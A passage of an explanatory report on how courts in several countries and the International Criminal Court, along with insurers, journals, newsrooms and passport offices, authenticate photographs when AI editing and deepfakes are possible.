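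A record that helps a court can also help someone trace a photographer. Nikon's record, for example, can identify the camera and the photographer and give the date and time. C2PA makes its records optional and allows people to remove sensitive details, but the World Privacy Forum warns that companies could override those protections in their own products. Someone photographing police violence may have much more reason to hide their location than a tenant photographing a bedroom for a landlord. Removing details also makes a record less useful, and privacy features can create opportunities for forgery. The Pixel leaves GPS data unprotected for privacy reasons, which lets a forger insert a false location. The researchers who found this flaw suggest additional signatures, which would let people remove a detail without leaving it open to alteration.

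If judges come to expect a signed record, people who cannot afford a recent phone will find it harder to prove what they photographed. Young and colleagues expect people to grow more sceptical of pictures without records as records become common. They say citizens' pictures of human rights abuses, for example, could be doubted. California's 2028 rule will not help anyone who keeps an old phone. Courts can avoid most of this unfairness by drawing no conclusion from a missing record unless there is evidence that the device would have made one.

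The most persistent objection is that users must depend on the companies that hold the keys. Nikon could invalidate every certificate it had issued without giving users a say. Apple's design depends on its own servers, and InfoQ reports complaints that its promise of anonymity does too. A company's stored records could also be lost if it went out of business. Brinsa argues that courts will increasingly rely on the record of how a file came to exist, and that someone usually owns that record.

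An open standard reduces this dependence because anyone can write a verifier and check a signature without the camera maker's help. Some dependence remains because somebody still has to decide which certificates to trust. A tenant is therefore safer with evidence from several sources that no single company controls, such as the native file, an early hash, the original message and a second photograph from another phone.

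## Courts outside the United States and international criminal courts

A US judge decides whether a reasonable factfinder could find a photograph genuine, and the jury, if there is one, decides whether it is. Outside the United States, some legal systems require a certificate or a second source of evidence, while others admit nearly everything and leave the parties to argue about how much weight it deserves. Juries are also rarer, so the same person often decides both whether to admit a photograph and whether to believe it.

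| System | What a photograph needs | Who decides whether it is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Some evidence that it is what the proponent says it is | Usually a judge alone, but a jury in some serious criminal trials |
| England and Wales | In criminal trials, some evidence of its origin and history | A jury in serious criminal trials, otherwise magistrates or a judge |
| India | A two-part certificate with a hash value, or the original device | A judge |
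| Scotland (criminal trials) | Proof of where it came from, and a second source for each crucial fact | A jury in serious cases, otherwise a judge |
| Sweden | Relevance | Judges, with lay judges in most criminal trials |
| International Criminal Court | Relevance, and enough value as proof to justify any unfairness | Three judges |

### Low thresholds in Canada and England

The Canada Evidence Act, which governs criminal trials and other federal matters, sets a test much like the US sufficiency standard. Under section 31.1, a party offering an electronic document must present evidence capable of supporting a finding that it is what it purports to be. *Authenticating evidence in the age of AI* (Merminod, Dingle and Nickerson, 2026) calls this "not an onerous standard" and notes that similar principles apply in civil cases across the country. In a 2021 Ontario family case about allegedly fake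 emails and texts, Justice McGee held that "some evidence" was enough, according to the technology lawyers' association CANTECH Law. The judge gave written reasons partly to warn other courts about messages that parents fabricate to damage each other's credibility.

In Canada, a party offering a recording as evidence doesn't have to prove that nobody altered it. Alberta's Court of Appeal held in *R. v. Bulldog* (2015) that other evidence that a video is substantially accurate can be enough. This is a sensible approach to AI edits, because if a tenant photographs a stain on a wall and uses AI to blur a family portrait hanging there, the photograph still shows the stain accurately.

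Canadian law also presumes that an electronic record is sound if the system that stored it was working properly. Kelly Friedman, a litigator interviewed by Mach, argues that many deepfakes could easily meet this standard. The presumption concerns the storage system, and the proponent must still authenticate the picture under section 31.1. But Friedman's complaint is fair in practice, since both tests are easy to pass. If the flatmate enlarged the stain and saved the result over the original, the presumption would still apply to the false picture because the tenant's phone stored it properly.

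Courts in England and Wales similarly presume that computers work properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal trial to show that the computer had been working properly, but Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999 and the presumption returned. It made it harder for hundreds of sub-postmasters to defend themselves against charges based on the Post Office's faulty Horizon accounting software. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on reforming the presumption. The ministry was concerned with evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and proposed to leave out material that a device merely records, such as digital photographs.

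Even a wider reform would do little about AI edits, because the problem is usually what a person did with a working device. The more relevant English rule comes from *R v Robson* (1972), where the judge required some evidence of a tape recording's origin and history before the jury could hear it. In larger civil cases, a party who receives a document from the other side is taken to accept its authenticity unless they give notice that they want it proved at trial. That rule would force the landlord to raise any suspicion early, while the tenant still had the phone. It doesn't apply to small claims, where many rent disputes belong.

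### The Canadian guidance for judges

On 20 October 2026 the Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees federally appointed judges, published guidance on evaluating digital media evidence. Mach (2026), in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*, reports that the guidance includes checklists for judges who suspect that AI created or altered an item. The guidance creates no new law. Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, discusses it from a defence lawyer's point of view.

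The checklists depend on how a party used AI. If an expert openly used AI software, the judge should ask how reliable it is, including whether anyone has tested it and knows its error rates. If a party presents AI-altered material as an ordinary record, as the landlord alleges, the main issue is authenticity. If AI only helped someone write a statement, that person is still responsible for it and must be able to explain the factual basis for each claim.

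The guidance also distinguishes a challenge to a file from a challenge to what the file shows. Logs and metadata can help prove that nobody changed a file after a system saved it, but they cannot prove that its content was real when first recorded. Under this distinction, a lawyer could not use a matching hash value to answer the landlord's claim about the size of the stain.

Another suggestion is that judges ask who is vouching for the picture and listen for phrases such as "I have no reason to doubt it", which show that a witness has a file but not that the witness knows whether it is accurate. This works well for exposing a second-hand picture, but it would not expose the flatmate's edit, because the tenant would vouch for that without hesitation.

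The guidance cites *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* as an example of a court penalising fabricated evidence. It warns judges not to rely on their own eyes, since visible flaws may disappear as AI tools improve. It treats commercial detectors as screening aids that cannot settle whether evidence is authentic, and expects a party relying on one to have an expert explain its method and error rates. The Canadian Press reports that Canadian researchers have had trouble making their own free detection tool work as well outside the laboratory as in it.

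The guidance's most useful advice is probably that judges should encourage parties to preserve and disclose native files early when a dispute about authenticity is foreseeable. Judges can do this in an ordinary case without an expert. But the guidance is not binding, and a tenant without a lawyer may have traded in the phone that held the original photograph before a judge can raise the issue.

### R. v. Medow and R. v. Cheng

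Canadian courts have mostly dealt with the issue in criminal cases where defendants claim that genuine recordings are fake. As of late October 2026, there were no reported civil rulings on an attempt to use deepfake evidence, according to Mach. The University of Oxford's *AI Justice Atlas Canada* (2026) describes many criminal cases about deepfakes.

The fullest discussion is in *R. v. Medow* (2025), a ruling of the Ontario Court of Justice. The charges, which included impersonating, obstructing and assaulting a police officer, arose from an encounter during a traffic stop. CANTECH Law's *That’s not me, that’s a deepfake!* (2026) explains that the officer's body camera and the police car's camera both recorded the whole encounter. The defendant suggested that the footage was digitally altered or even a deepfake, as part of a police conspiracy to frame him.

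Justice Brock Jones accepted without proof that realistic deepfake technology is widespread and can be highly deceptive. But the judge refused to infer that anyone had altered the footage in the case to incriminate the defendant, and warned that as fakes become more convincing, courts must not let the hearing on whether to admit digital evidence be "rendered meaningless".

The two cameras make the result easier to defend, because a forger would have had to alter both recordings consistently. They offer less protection than the many independent recordings of the Capitol attack, because the police controlled both cameras. A defendant who alleges a police conspiracy would reasonably want the original files and storage logs, and a court that demands specific evidence of tampering should make sure the defence can get those records.

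According to Lee, the same court agreed in *R. v. Cheng* (2025) that it had to consider the weight of the exhibits carefully because electronic records might have been manipulated. This is compatible with *Medow*, since a general risk of manipulation can be a reason to look for supporting evidence without being a reason to reject a particular exhibit. Ontario's Court of Appeal had gone somewhat further in *R. v. Aslami* (2021), where Justice Nordheimer observed that some electronic evidence may need an expert to authenticate it because people can falsify it in so many ways.

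The Ontario Court of Justice sits without juries, so a judge who excludes a fake has already seen it and must try to disregard it. Law Times' *Ontario judges weigh AI's risks and rewards in the courts* reports an argument that someone other than the trial judge or factfinder should therefore decide whether an item is fake before it reaches them. A separate judge could do this in a murder trial, but would cost too much in a small dispute, such as one about a ceiling. However, a judge sitting alone must explain the decision, so an appeals court can check why the judge believed a photograph, which it can't do with a jury because juries don't give reasons.

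### Ontario's proposed presumption against undisclosed AI

Ontario may soon give civil judges a stronger power through draft rules on AI evidence, which its Civil Rules Committee has sent to the province's attorney general. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reported that revised text was due in November.

When a party admits using AI, the court could require details of the system, its training data and the instructions it received, along with evidence that it is valid and reliable. Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee, told Wilbur that the wording of an instruction can distort the answer. Judges would not force parties to reveal their instructions, which may be legally privileged, but could refuse to admit the evidence if a party withheld them. Asking for the instructions makes sense for pictures too, because a tenant who told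 an AI tool to "brighten the photo" can more plausibly claim that the result is accurate than one who told it to "make the damage clearer".

If a party had not disclosed the use of AI and the court found that AI had generated the item, the court would presume it inadmissible. The presumption would keep out a proven fake, but it would not help a judge determine whether a photograph is fake, so the landlord would still need evidence of the edit. The rule could also affect honest people, such as a tenant who didn't think to mention that AI had removed a reflection from the picture. The tenant could probably try to rebut the presumption by showing that the edit had not changed the stain.

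Administrative tribunals are more flexible about evidence. In *Breton v. Ministry of Health and Social Services* (2025), Quebec's information-access commission acknowledged that AI-generated evidence can mislead, but admitted some AI-generated documents because source documents corroborated them. Merminod and colleagues note that the commission also relied on administrative law's looser evidence rules. Ontario's rent disputes usually go to a tribunal with similar freedom, so the new civil rules might never apply to the ceiling photograph.

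### Certificates in India and corroboration in Scotland

In India, a party offering a copy of an electronic record as evidence must attach a certificate under section 63 of the Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam, the evidence law that took effect in July 2024. The person in charge of the device completes one part of the certificate, and an expert completes the other. Both parts state the file's hash value and the algorithm that produced it. The older law required a certificate but not a hash value.

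The certificate makes it hard to swap or alter the file once the case has begun. It is a condition of admission, so a court can exclude a genuine picture because the form is missing. The US certificates under Rule 902 instead replace a live witness. Under either system, someone could truthfully certify a file that the flatmate had already edited.

Bringing the phone to court may suit the tenant better than getting a certificate. India's Supreme Court held in *Arjun Panditrao Khotkar v. Kailash Kushanrao Gorantyal* (2020), under the older law, that the certificate is unnecessary if the owner of the original device brings it to court and testifies about it. This costs less than hiring an expert, and it lets the landlord's side ask what else is on the phone.

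Scottish criminal law requires corroboration, which means the prosecution must prove each crucial fact, such as the identity of the offender, with evidence from at least two independent sources. A fabricated photograph alone should therefore never be enough for a conviction. However, it can be difficult to decide when a photograph is a separate source. If a woman says her partner hit her and produces a picture of a bruise from her own phone, the picture depends on her word for its date and accuracy. Treating it as independent would let a forger corroborate a false accusation, but rejecting it could leave an honest victim without enough evidence if nobody else saw the crime.

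In Scotland, once a recording's origin is proved, jurors may use the images to establish what happened, even if the witnesses remember it differently, as the appeal court held in *Gubinas v. HM Advocate* (2017). This rule is reasonable for footage from a shop's security camera, but it makes proof of origin the most important part of the case when a phone video has passed through several hands. Scotland abolished the corroboration requirement for civil claims in 1988, so the tenant could win there on the photograph and testimony alone.

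### Free evaluation of evidence in Sweden

Many civil-law countries, whose legal systems descend from continental European codes, have few admissibility rules. Sweden's Code of Judicial Procedure lets parties offer almost any relevant evidence, and chapter 35 requires the court to decide what has been proved after conscientiously examining everything in the case. Lawyers call this free evaluation of evidence. A Swedish party doesn't have to pass an authentication test before the court looks at a photograph, so the system only slightly resembles the US authentication rule, although Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva present the two as analogous. Their proposed minimum likelihood ratio for admission would not suit a system where judges may weigh weak evidence along with everything else.

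A Swedish court would look at the ceiling photograph, hear the tenant and the landlord, and decide how much the picture proved. If the tenant had no good reason for refusing to hand over the phone, the court could count the refusal against the tenant. It would not need to rule on whether the landlord had first offered enough evidence of fabrication, or on who then had to prove that the photograph was authentic.

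The Swedish approach suits partial edits because the court can accept that a picture shows the right room and still doubt the size of the stain. It also protects people who have lost the native file for innocent reasons. Its main drawback is that every fake reaches the people who decide the case, including the lay judges who sit beside a professional judge in most criminal trials. Parties also do not have to produce the native file at the outset, so the other side has to think to ask for it. The approach therefore depends more than the others on how carefully the court reasons about a picture it has already seen, and on whether its written reasons show that it considered other evidence.

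### Open-source images at the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries individuals for war crimes, crimes against humanity, genocide and aggression. Much of its evidence comes from ordinary phones in war zones, often through social media. Investigators call such material open-source evidence when it is publicly available. Under article 69(4) of the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, judges may decide whether to admit an item by considering its value as proof and any prejudice to a fair trial. They have often postponed that assessment until their final judgment, when they can compare the item with the rest of the evidence. As in Sweden, most of the argument is then about how much weight the evidence deserves.

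In August 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander accused over the killing of 33 people. The judges relied heavily on videos of executions, several of them posted on social media. The warrant showed that the court would act on such material, but a warrant requires only reasonable grounds to believe that a person committed a crime. Gunmen killed al-Werfalli in 2021, so the defence never challenged the videos at a trial.

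The 2012 conviction of Thomas Lubanga for using child soldiers in the Democratic Republic of the Congo is a better guide to how judges use pictures as proof. The trial judges watched videos and concluded from the soldiers' appearance that some were clearly under 15, and the appeals judges upheld this reasoning. Nobody alleged a deepfake, but an AI edit could now make a soldier of 17 look 13 without changing the uniform, the camp or the commander, so checking where the video was filmed would not reveal the edit.

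The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, from the UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley, is the best-known guide to collecting this material, but it isn't binding. It advises investigators to save the web address, the page's source code, the media file and any metadata, to record who collected them and when, and to calculate a hash value. Investigators then check the source, the file's technical features and what the picture shows, for instance by matching buildings to satellite images.

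The hash cannot reveal an edit made before collection, a problem that controlled-capture apps such as eyeWitness to Atrocities are designed to address. For most conflict footage, the best protection is independent evidence of the same event. Unlike the tenant, investigators of a massacre can often find such evidence.

### A proposed threshold for claims of fabrication

No ICC judges have yet ruled on a fully argued claim that AI fabricated an exhibit. Dashti (2026), in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, a paper from the University of Tehran, proposes how they should handle one. "Synthetic doubt" is Dashti's name for an objection that an item may be AI-made or AI-altered. Such an objection can be worth making even if it fails, because the accused can raise it cheaply and the other side may have to pay for experts to answer it. The proposal has three stages:

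1. The proponent explains where the item came from, how investigators preserved it and any known use of AI. A decisive recording of an order to kill needs more support than a picture offered as background.
2. The objector gives a concrete reason for suspicion, such as inconsistent metadata, conflicting versions or a documented detector alert about a particular face. Saying that deepfakes exist is not enough, and nor is a bare screenshot of a detector's score.
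3. The judges carry out a review in proportion to the item's importance and the seriousness of the doubt. They can order disclosure, hear an expert, look for corroboration, give the item less weight or, exceptionally, exclude it.

The main legal difficulty is that requiring defendants to justify an objection might seem to violate article 67(1)(i) of the Rome Statute, which protects the accused from any reversal of the burden of proof or "any onus of rebuttal". Dashti answers that the defendant has to give a reason for a closer look but does not have to prove anything, and that the prosecution must still prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Dashti compares this with the court's rule that defendants must give notice of an alibi, which helps the judges organise the trial without making the defendant prove innocence.

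The answer is persuasive as long as the second stage stays easy to pass. A defendant whose objection fails can still argue that the footage deserves little weight, but may have lost the only realistic chance to have an expert examine it. Dashti therefore wants a lower threshold when the prosecution holds the original file or collection notes, and wants judges to consider ordering disclosure before rejecting an objection as too vague. Those safeguards would also have helped the defence in *Medow*, if it lacked access to the police's original files.

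Dashti's test is less severe than draft US Rule 901(c), under which a successful challenge would require the proponent to prove authenticity or have the item excluded. At the ICC, a challenge would succeed if it gave a concrete reason for doubt, but it would lead only to a review. This seems to suit a court without a jury better, since judges who have moderate doubts about an item can give it less weight.

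The paper is less convincing about which reasons should count as grounds for a review. It warns that lost originals and missing metadata often result innocently from reposting, and that people can exploit them to allege manipulation. Yet it lists missing original files and a broken chain of custody among the concrete reasons that could justify a review. Much genuine conflict footage has both problems, so a defence lawyer could raise an acceptable objection to almost any video from social media. Judges could avoid this by asking whether the problem is more common in fakes than in genuine footage of the same kind. A missing original is weak evidence of manipulation if a frightened witness posted the clip anonymously and then deleted it, but much stronger evidence if the person who filmed it still has the phone and refuses to produce it.

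## How insurers, scientific journals, newsrooms and identity offices check photographs

Insurers, scientific journals, newsrooms and passport offices check far more photographs than courts do, often within hours and without cross-examining anyone. But they can do things a judge rarely does, such as sending somebody to inspect damaged property, asking a laboratory to repeat an experiment or taking the picture themselves.

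### Insurance claims

After a minor accident, a driver typically uploads a few photographs, and the insurer compares them with the policy, the driver's account and the repair estimate. Software can search earlier claims for the same picture. If something looks wrong, an investigator may ask for the original file or inspect the car.

Autotrade.ie's *AI being used for fraudulent vehicle insurance claims* gives two examples from the British insurer Admiral. In one, someone reused a picture of a damaged car, with a different number plate, to support a second claim. In the other, someone used Photoshop to add damage to the rear of a car. A search of earlier claims could catch the first trick, because everything except the plate would match. It would miss the second, but a mechanic inspecting the car would see that the damage wasn't there.

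Insurers' published figures don't show how common AI-generated or AI-edited pictures are in claims. Admiral detected £86.8 million of fraudulent claims in 2025, up 71% on the year before, and Aviva (2026) identified more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million. Both totals cover every kind of fraud. Aviva reports a growing number of AI-generated images, particularly in motor claims, but doesn't give a count. People in the industry also repeat that deepfake claims rose 300%. Ventavid, a vendor, traced that figure to Allianz UK, which had compared 2021/22 with 2022/23 and counted cases where people used ordinary editing apps to alter genuine pictures and documents.

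Some insurers now have customers take photographs in a controlled-capture app, which prompts them for particular views, such as the whole car and a close-up of the dent. Like the apps for human rights work, it can't rule out that the customer photographed a screen or staged the damage. It also can't help with pictures that have to predate the claim, such as one of a stolen necklace.

An inspection costs more, but it tests the damage itself rather than a photograph of it. If the landlord in the ceiling case had claimed for the leak on a buildings policy, a loss adjuster could have measured the stain before the painter arrived.

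Aviva and Admiral do not report how many honest claims their checks flagged, so their totals do not show how accurate the checks are. O'Hanlon (2026), in *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI*, reports that Sarah Durkin, who directs investigations at a British firm of loss adjusters, is concerned about genuine evidence being rejected. Australian insurers say their defences have not kept pace with doctored photos, according to Insurance Business' *AI is making fake claims easy. Australia's insurers are fighting back together* (2026).

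Aviva rejects entire home claims when it finds that customers have exaggerated genuine damage, and the UK's Insurance Act 2015 allows this. In *Versloot Dredging v HDI Gerling* (2016), the UK Supreme Court recognised an exception for lies that make no difference to what the insurer owes. A customer who uses AI to make a real break-in look more obvious, without claiming anything extra, should therefore keep the claim, while one who enlarges a stain to get a bigger payment would lose all of it.

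American insurers are often more cautious. Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026) explains that they must consider whether they can prove deliberate deception, and whether a customer with some real damage could accuse them of bad faith. Many pay the undisputed part of a claim and refuse the rest. This limits the harm to an honest customer when the insurer is wrong, but it also means a cheat risks little, as happens when a court merely excludes a false exhibit.

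A British customer who thinks the insurer is wrong can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free, and its decision binds the insurer if the customer accepts it. The customer will need evidence, and an adviser quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *AI-created images in insurance fraud and the impacts on clients, advisors* recommends keeping original files, receipts and serial numbers, and regularly filming a walk through the home before any loss occurs.

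### Figures in scientific papers

Journals cannot watch scientists take pictures in their laboratories, so they check the figures afterwards. Chaturvedi, Hibbard and colleagues (2025), in *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy*, describe a year-long trial at the fifteen journals of the American Society for Microbiology:

1. Software called Imagetwin compared the images in each accepted paper with one another and with a database of published images.
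2. An image specialist looked at every match.
3. The specialist laid the two images over each other in Photoshop, which subtracts one from the other and shows black wherever they are identical.
4. If all three steps pointed to a problem, the ethics team asked the authors to explain and, where necessary, to send the original data.

Together with the society's older checks, this found problems in 410 of 2,627 papers. Of these, 248 had duplicated images, 125 had images that authors had joined from parts without saying so, and 37 had images that authors had enhanced only in part. Most of the problems were innocent, such as a placeholder that nobody had replaced. Editors had to discuss twelve papers, and six of those had their acceptance withdrawn because the authors had no satisfactory explanation or could not produce the data.

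So a high rate of flagged figures does not mean a high rate of fraud. The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Future of Image Integrity in Scientific Research* (2024) cites an image analyst's estimate that checks flag 20 to 35% of manuscripts that are otherwise ready for publication. If the microbiology trial is typical, authors can resolve the problems in nearly all of those manuscripts.

The duplication rate was 9.4% among the papers that Chaturvedi and colleagues screened. They report 3.9% because they divided by all 6,416 accepted papers, including those with no images that the software could check. That figure is almost the same as in a well-known 2016 study, and they infer that the problem has not grown. Neither figure can be fairly compared with the 2016 rate, because the earlier study covered only papers with a common type of laboratory image, and people searched them by eye. The evidence on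 staff time is clearer. Resolving a problem took an average of 1.5 hours before publication and up to ten hours after it.

Imagetwin looks for images that authors have used before, so it may find no match for a new AI image. Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, tested how well people and detectors spot such images. They took 52 published pictures, some of western blots, in which dark bands indicate how much of a protein is present, and others of tumours grown in mice. They told OpenAI's image tool to reverse the result each picture showed and keep the background, and usually had a convincing forgery after five to ten attempts.

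In a study by Luo and colleagues, 24 researchers with PhDs, all active peer reviewers, flagged 38.5% of the forgeries and 38.5% of the genuine pictures, so a flag was no evidence of forgery. The best of three commercial detectors rated a forgery as more suspicious than a genuine picture 79% of the time, and the worst did no better than chance. Gosselin (2025), in *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers*, had already reached a similar conclusion about detectors. Luo and colleagues tested only their successful forgeries, which are harder to catch than average ones, but a dishonest scientist would also discard failed attempts.

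Journals have been advised to demand uncropped original images, check metadata and ask reviewers to look for results that make no biological sense. Demanding originals would probably help most, because someone forging a blot, for example, would have to invent a whole membrane that agrees with the cropped figure and with the paper's other experiments. Checking metadata could cause problems for many honest authors, since ordinary software often strips it when someone exports a figure. Large publishers such as Elsevier and Springer Nature ban AI-generated figures, with some exceptions. A ban makes it easier to punish an author but doesn't help editors detect AI-generated figures.

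Accused authors can clear themselves in an unusual way, by repeating the experiment. The microbiology journals asked for this in three of the twelve difficult cases and accepted data from earlier repeats in three others. Repeating an experiment can be slow and expensive, and an honest scientist who no longer has the original data may still lose the paper. After publication, the greater risk is that problems go uncorrected. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*, a study of research on a type of brain haemorrhage, found that publishers had corrected few of the articles with problems.

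### Verification in newsrooms

A journalist who finds a picture on social media starts by looking for the earliest copy, because many misleading pictures are real photographs from another place or year. The journalist then contacts the person who posted it, asks for the native file and any pictures taken just before and after, and compares buildings and road signs with maps and satellite images. Shadows and weather records can confirm the time. These checks work well against old pictures with new captions, but much less well against an AI edit of a real scene.

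In December 2025, shortly after a small earthquake, a hoax picture appeared online that seemed to show serious damage to Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster, in northern England. According to the BBC, Network Rail learned of it at about 12:30 a.m. and stopped trains while staff inspected the bridge. The hoax delayed 32 trains, and the line fully reopened at around 2 a.m.

The usual checks would have made the picture more believable, because the bridge was real and recognisable and the earthquake had happened. A BBC journalist put the picture through an AI chatbot, which pointed out places where someone might have manipulated it. That was a reason for suspicion but weak proof, because AI models do badly on partial edits. People settled the matter by going to look at the bridge. The engineers found it safe, and a BBC reporter photographed it undamaged.

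Network Rail was right to act on a picture it could not verify, because ignoring a genuine one might have killed people. A newsroom has an incentive to wait instead, because a ninety-minute delay means little more than being second with the story.

Reporters often can't visit the place where a photograph was taken, so they rely heavily on knowing the photographer. In August 2025 the chatbot Grok told users that a photograph of a starving girl in Gaza showed a Yemeni child in 2018. The news agency AFP could rebut this at once because its own photographer, Omar al-Qattaa, had taken the picture in Gaza City that month, and it knew the girl's name. Someone who had posted the same picture without an agency's backing would have found it much harder to persuade anyone. Photographers can't appeal an editor's decision not to trust a picture, but they can offer the native file or try another outlet.

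Photo agencies have less control over pictures that other people supply. In March 2024 Kensington Palace issued a family portrait of the Princess of Wales, and several large agencies distributed it. They withdrew it after noticing that part of a child's sleeve did not line up. The princess apologised for editing the picture, but the palace declined to release the unedited version.

Photo contests can require the original camera file. World Press Photo asks for it from entrants in the later rounds, and in 2015 it disqualified about a fifth of the pictures that had reached the next-to-last round. This shows that comparing files catches alterations, but most of those photographers had gone too far with ordinary editing, so it doesn't show how well the method would work against a determined AI forger. Reuters, by contrast, told freelancers that year to stop sending pictures converted from raw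 files and to send the JPEGs saved by the camera, which arrive sooner and leave less room for processing.

### Passport photographs

Passport offices worry most about morphs, which are photographs that blend two people's faces. Ngan and Grother (2025) explain in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, that both people can then travel on one genuine passport, because each looks enough like the picture to satisfy a border guard or face recognition software. A German police specialist quoted in Biometric Update's *EAB examines biometric enrollment integrity protections against face morphing* warned that only 30% of another person's features can be enough for a match.

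Nobody knows how many morphs are in circulation. Science Norway reported in 2024 that border inspectors around Europe had found more than 1,000. Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing* describes a survey of 20 agencies in which about half had never found a morph and the rest had found between one and five. At a later conference, ten of 112 respondents reported more than 200 incidents each in 2024. The differences may come from how hard each agency looks.

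Close inspection by eye is not enough, though. EINSTEIN Consortium's *Man vs Machine* (2026) describes a study in which 572 people, most of them professionals, judged whether a document photograph was a morph. Even with a trusted live picture for comparison, border guards were right only 64.7% of the time and face comparison experts 72.6%, while guessing would give 50%. Training may not help much. In research covered by Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*, untrained people accepted just over two thirds of evenly blended morphs, and telling them about morphs improved their results by only 10%.

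Software that examines a single photograph is good at detecting morphs made with tools covered in its training, but often very bad at detecting others. Software that compares the photograph with a trusted picture works better on morphs from unfamiliar tools. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports that one of the leading comparison programs catches roughly 72% of morphs while wrongly flagging one genuine photograph in a hundred.

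A program that detects morphs (photographs that blend two people's faces) can produce mostly false alarms when an identity office uses it on every applicant, even if it wrongly flags only 1% of honest ones. Germany issues about 14 million identity documents a year. If one application in 10,000 contained a morph, the program would catch about 1,000 of the 1,400 morphs and wrongly flag about 140,000 honest applicants. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

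Staff should therefore look more closely at a flagged photograph. Ngan and Grother suggest that staff inspect the photograph and its metadata, compare it with the applicant's earlier pictures, then reject the application and ask for a new photograph, taken at a trusted site if possible. It would be fairer to let applicants come to the office for a new photograph before rejecting the application, since that would resolve the problem for honest applicants, particularly as the guide also tells offices to keep the file as evidence of possible fraud.

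Taking every picture at the office avoids most of this. Estonia, Kosovo, Norway and Sweden had already switched, mainly to improve security, when researchers interviewed their passport officials for *Live Enrolment for Identity Documents in Europe*. Germany stopped accepting paper photographs from applicants in May 2025. ICAO's *Deployment of live enrollment of facial images in Germany* (2025), a presentation by the country's interior ministry, explains that applicants can now use a machine at the office or go to a registered photographer, who proves their own identity electronically, uploads the encrypted picture to a certified cloud service and gives the applicant a code. The office uses the code to fetch the picture, so the applicant never handles the file.

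Letting photographers upload pictures was a compromise made after their trade associations objected. It is less secure than capture at the office because a dishonest photographer could upload a morph, though the office would know who had sent it. In August 2025 only about half of the pictures came from on-site capture. At an unattended booth, an applicant might hold up a tablet showing a morph, so the booth has to be able to detect this.

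Other gaps will take years to close. German adult passports generally last ten years, so a morphed photo accepted in early 2025 could still work in 2035. In other countries, people renewing a document can often send in their own photo, according to a researcher at a workshop reported by the European Association for Biometrics (EAB, 2026).

### Controlling the camera or checking the scene

These institutions differ most in whether they can decide who takes the picture, and in what they can check if they can't.

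| Institution | Can it control capture? | Best independent check | Remedy for a wrongly accused person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Often, if the damage still exists | Inspecting the damage | Original files and other records, then an ombudsman or court |
| Journal | Hardly ever | Original data or a repeated experiment | Producing the data or repeating the work |
| Newsroom | Only with its own photographers | A site visit or other people's pictures | Offering the native file, with no right of appeal |
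| Passport office | Yes, if the law requires it | The applicant in person | A new photograph at a trusted site |

The table supports the view that institutions should control capture where possible and otherwise look for corroboration. However, the argument for controlling capture rests mostly on logic. An applicant who never handles the file cannot edit it, but Germany can't show that its new rule has reduced morphs because nobody counted them before the rule. Insurers have even weaker evidence, since the published fraud totals don't separate claims made through a capture app from other claims.

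Corroboration has somewhat better evidence behind it. It exposed the Lancaster hoax within hours, and original data let the microbiology journals resolve nearly all of their concerns without revoking an acceptance. Corroboration is also useful when a photograph is known to be unedited. An insurer's app can guarantee that a picture of a smashed bumper is unedited even if the owner has just smashed it on purpose, but an adjuster who examines the car might notice that the dent doesn't fit the claimed accident.

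Both methods depend on timing, because the subject of a photograph may change before anyone checks it. A passport office can photograph a face again next week, but nobody can inspect a car's dent after a garage has repaired it.
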